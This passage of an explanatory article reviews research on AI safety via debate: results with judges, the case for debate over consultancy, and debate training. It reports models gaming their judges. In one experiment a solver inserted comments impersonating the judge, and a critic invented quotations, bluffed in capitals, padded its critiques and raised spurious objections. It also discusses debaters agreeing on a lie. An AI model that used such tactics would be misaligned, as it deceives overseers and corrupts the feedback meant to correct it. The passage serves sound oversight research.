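In more recent experiments, the judge is often a general-purpose language model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that such a model may be a poor substitute for a person. They had Claude Opus 4.5 debate ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, or before and after questioning a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements.

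| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People | Single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, and both language models had less room to improve. Still, a developer who tested these debates only on Claude Sonnet 4 would have wrongly concluded that they don't help people. The human result is encouraging because the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, although 58 percent is not much better than guessing.

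### One adviser or two debaters

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser. Consultancy stands in for RLHF, where a rater sees an answer without hearing from an opponent. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, describes the standard test, in which a judge answers a question about a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that they have not read. The debaters have read it and can show the judge verified quotations. In consultancy, the adviser has a 50 percent chance of arguing for the wrong answer.

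*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, reports that earlier debates of one or two turns had not significantly helped judges. In the 2023 study, judges could question the debaters between turns. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in that study and in two from 2024, by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues. When people judged consultancies, many errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

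Khan and colleagues also found that judges did better when the debaters were optimized to be persuasive, as Carro and colleagues note. Skill at persuasion can therefore help a judge find the truth if both sides have it. But these debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when debaters had no such advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

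### What training teaches debaters about their judge

In most of these experiments, nobody trained the debaters to win. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained them with a form of direct preference optimization, which reintroduces a choice formula through the training algorithm. Judges became more accurate, whereas an earlier attempt had produced no significant gain. The researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, which was wrong half the time. The result therefore concerns how well judges choose between answers, and doesn't show that debaters learn to give true ones.

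Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested that directly at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). One policy plays both Alice, who solves a math problem, and Bob, who criticizes her solution. A weaker, fixed language model votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's is the remaining share. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

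Without Bob, Alice's reward rose, but the accuracy of the solutions eventually fell. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90 percent of solutions contained these comments by 30 percent of the way through training, and almost all did by the 60 percent mark. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob, late versions of Alice did not behave this way, and the judge's verdicts stayed about as correlated with the truth as before. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without Bob and 77.3 percent when a program checked the answers. The gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters when developers have no answer key they can use to decide when to stop training.

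Bob also exploited the judge. In early runs, Bob won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, which the judge favored. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think exploiting the judge is probably the default result of debate training without such limits. They also told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but confirming them earned no reward, and Bob rarely did so by late in training.

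Bob's tactics depended on the judge. Against the standard judge, Bob mostly pointed out skipped steps or quibbled about a problem's wording. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, and Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and bluffed in capital letters. The starting policy and the task were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from adapting to the judge, but Bob could have adapted just by forming a habit of bluffing because it had been rewarded.

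In another experiment, the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems. Skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) also found that solutions improved, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy for the policy. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) selected the best of many outputs instead of training. Where this selection overfitted to the judge, adding more rounds of debate helped. Optimizing both sides was not measurably better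 than optimizing only the proposer against a fixed critic.

### When an opponent can undo manipulation

Irving and colleagues anticipated the objection that training a very capable AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. They answer that if one debater tries to manipulate the judge, the other can win by pointing it out. They also advise keeping statements short, because they assume one short sentence is unlikely to take control of a person's judgment. Rewarding both debaters for appearing honest would be worse, because they could then agree on a lie.

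This also responds to Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about independent checks. Bob knows the judge too, and earns a reward for finding the objection that will change the judge's mind, so the check doesn't depend on Alice's ignorance of the judge.

The reply depends on how the judge responds to objections. Suppose Bob attacks every answer. Let c be the share of false answers that the judge then rejects, and f the share of true answers that the judge rejects. Alice wins with probability 1 − f by telling the truth and 1 − c by lying, so honesty pays exactly when

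c > f

If the judge rejects 70 percent of false answers and 40 percent of true ones, Alice wins 60 percent of the time when she is honest and 30 percent when she lies. If the judge believes invented flaws as readily as real ones, Bob's attacks give Alice no reason to be honest. Letting Alice answer Bob can help. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal made the weakened judge nearly as accurate as the stronger judge was without a rebuttal, although Alice's rebuttals also used capitals and accusations.

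Bob may also know the truth but be unable to convey it. Bob learned to classify solutions correctly when Kenton and colleagues rewarded correct classification. Progress was slow when they instead rewarded Bob for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's decisions were too inconsistent or too hard to change.

Manipulation can sway human judges as well. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. The rewrites moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only rewrites that had moved at least one of six language models, so ordinary rhetoric might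 have less effect. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the experiment shows that people need correcting but doesn't test whether an opponent could correct them by exposing the tricks.

The condition c > f can hold on average and still fail on questions where people share a firm misconception. Irving and colleagues ask whether any argument would change the judge's mind if Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes. If none would, Bob has no reason to object, and training teaches both debaters to repeat the falsehood.

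One proposal is to use several judges or give better judges more weight. Carro and colleagues tried weighted voting, which raised human accuracy from 46 to 65 percent, but no such method significantly improved the accuracy of groups of language models. Voting can't remove an error that most of the judges share. *Can we trust the judge*, a forum post, proposes modeling human judgment with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between a judge's ability to tell true from false and a general readiness to say "true". Researchers could then fit an explicit model of the judge to verdicts on questions with known answers, instead of assuming that the judge is reliable.

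Irving has since described debate as a shortcut for a much larger process, in which people would examine every branch of an argument. If people are systematically biased, that process can reach the wrong conclusion even when carried out in full. Irving's example is that people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes, which matters because many organizations plan to use methods like debate to supervise AI systems that do safety research.
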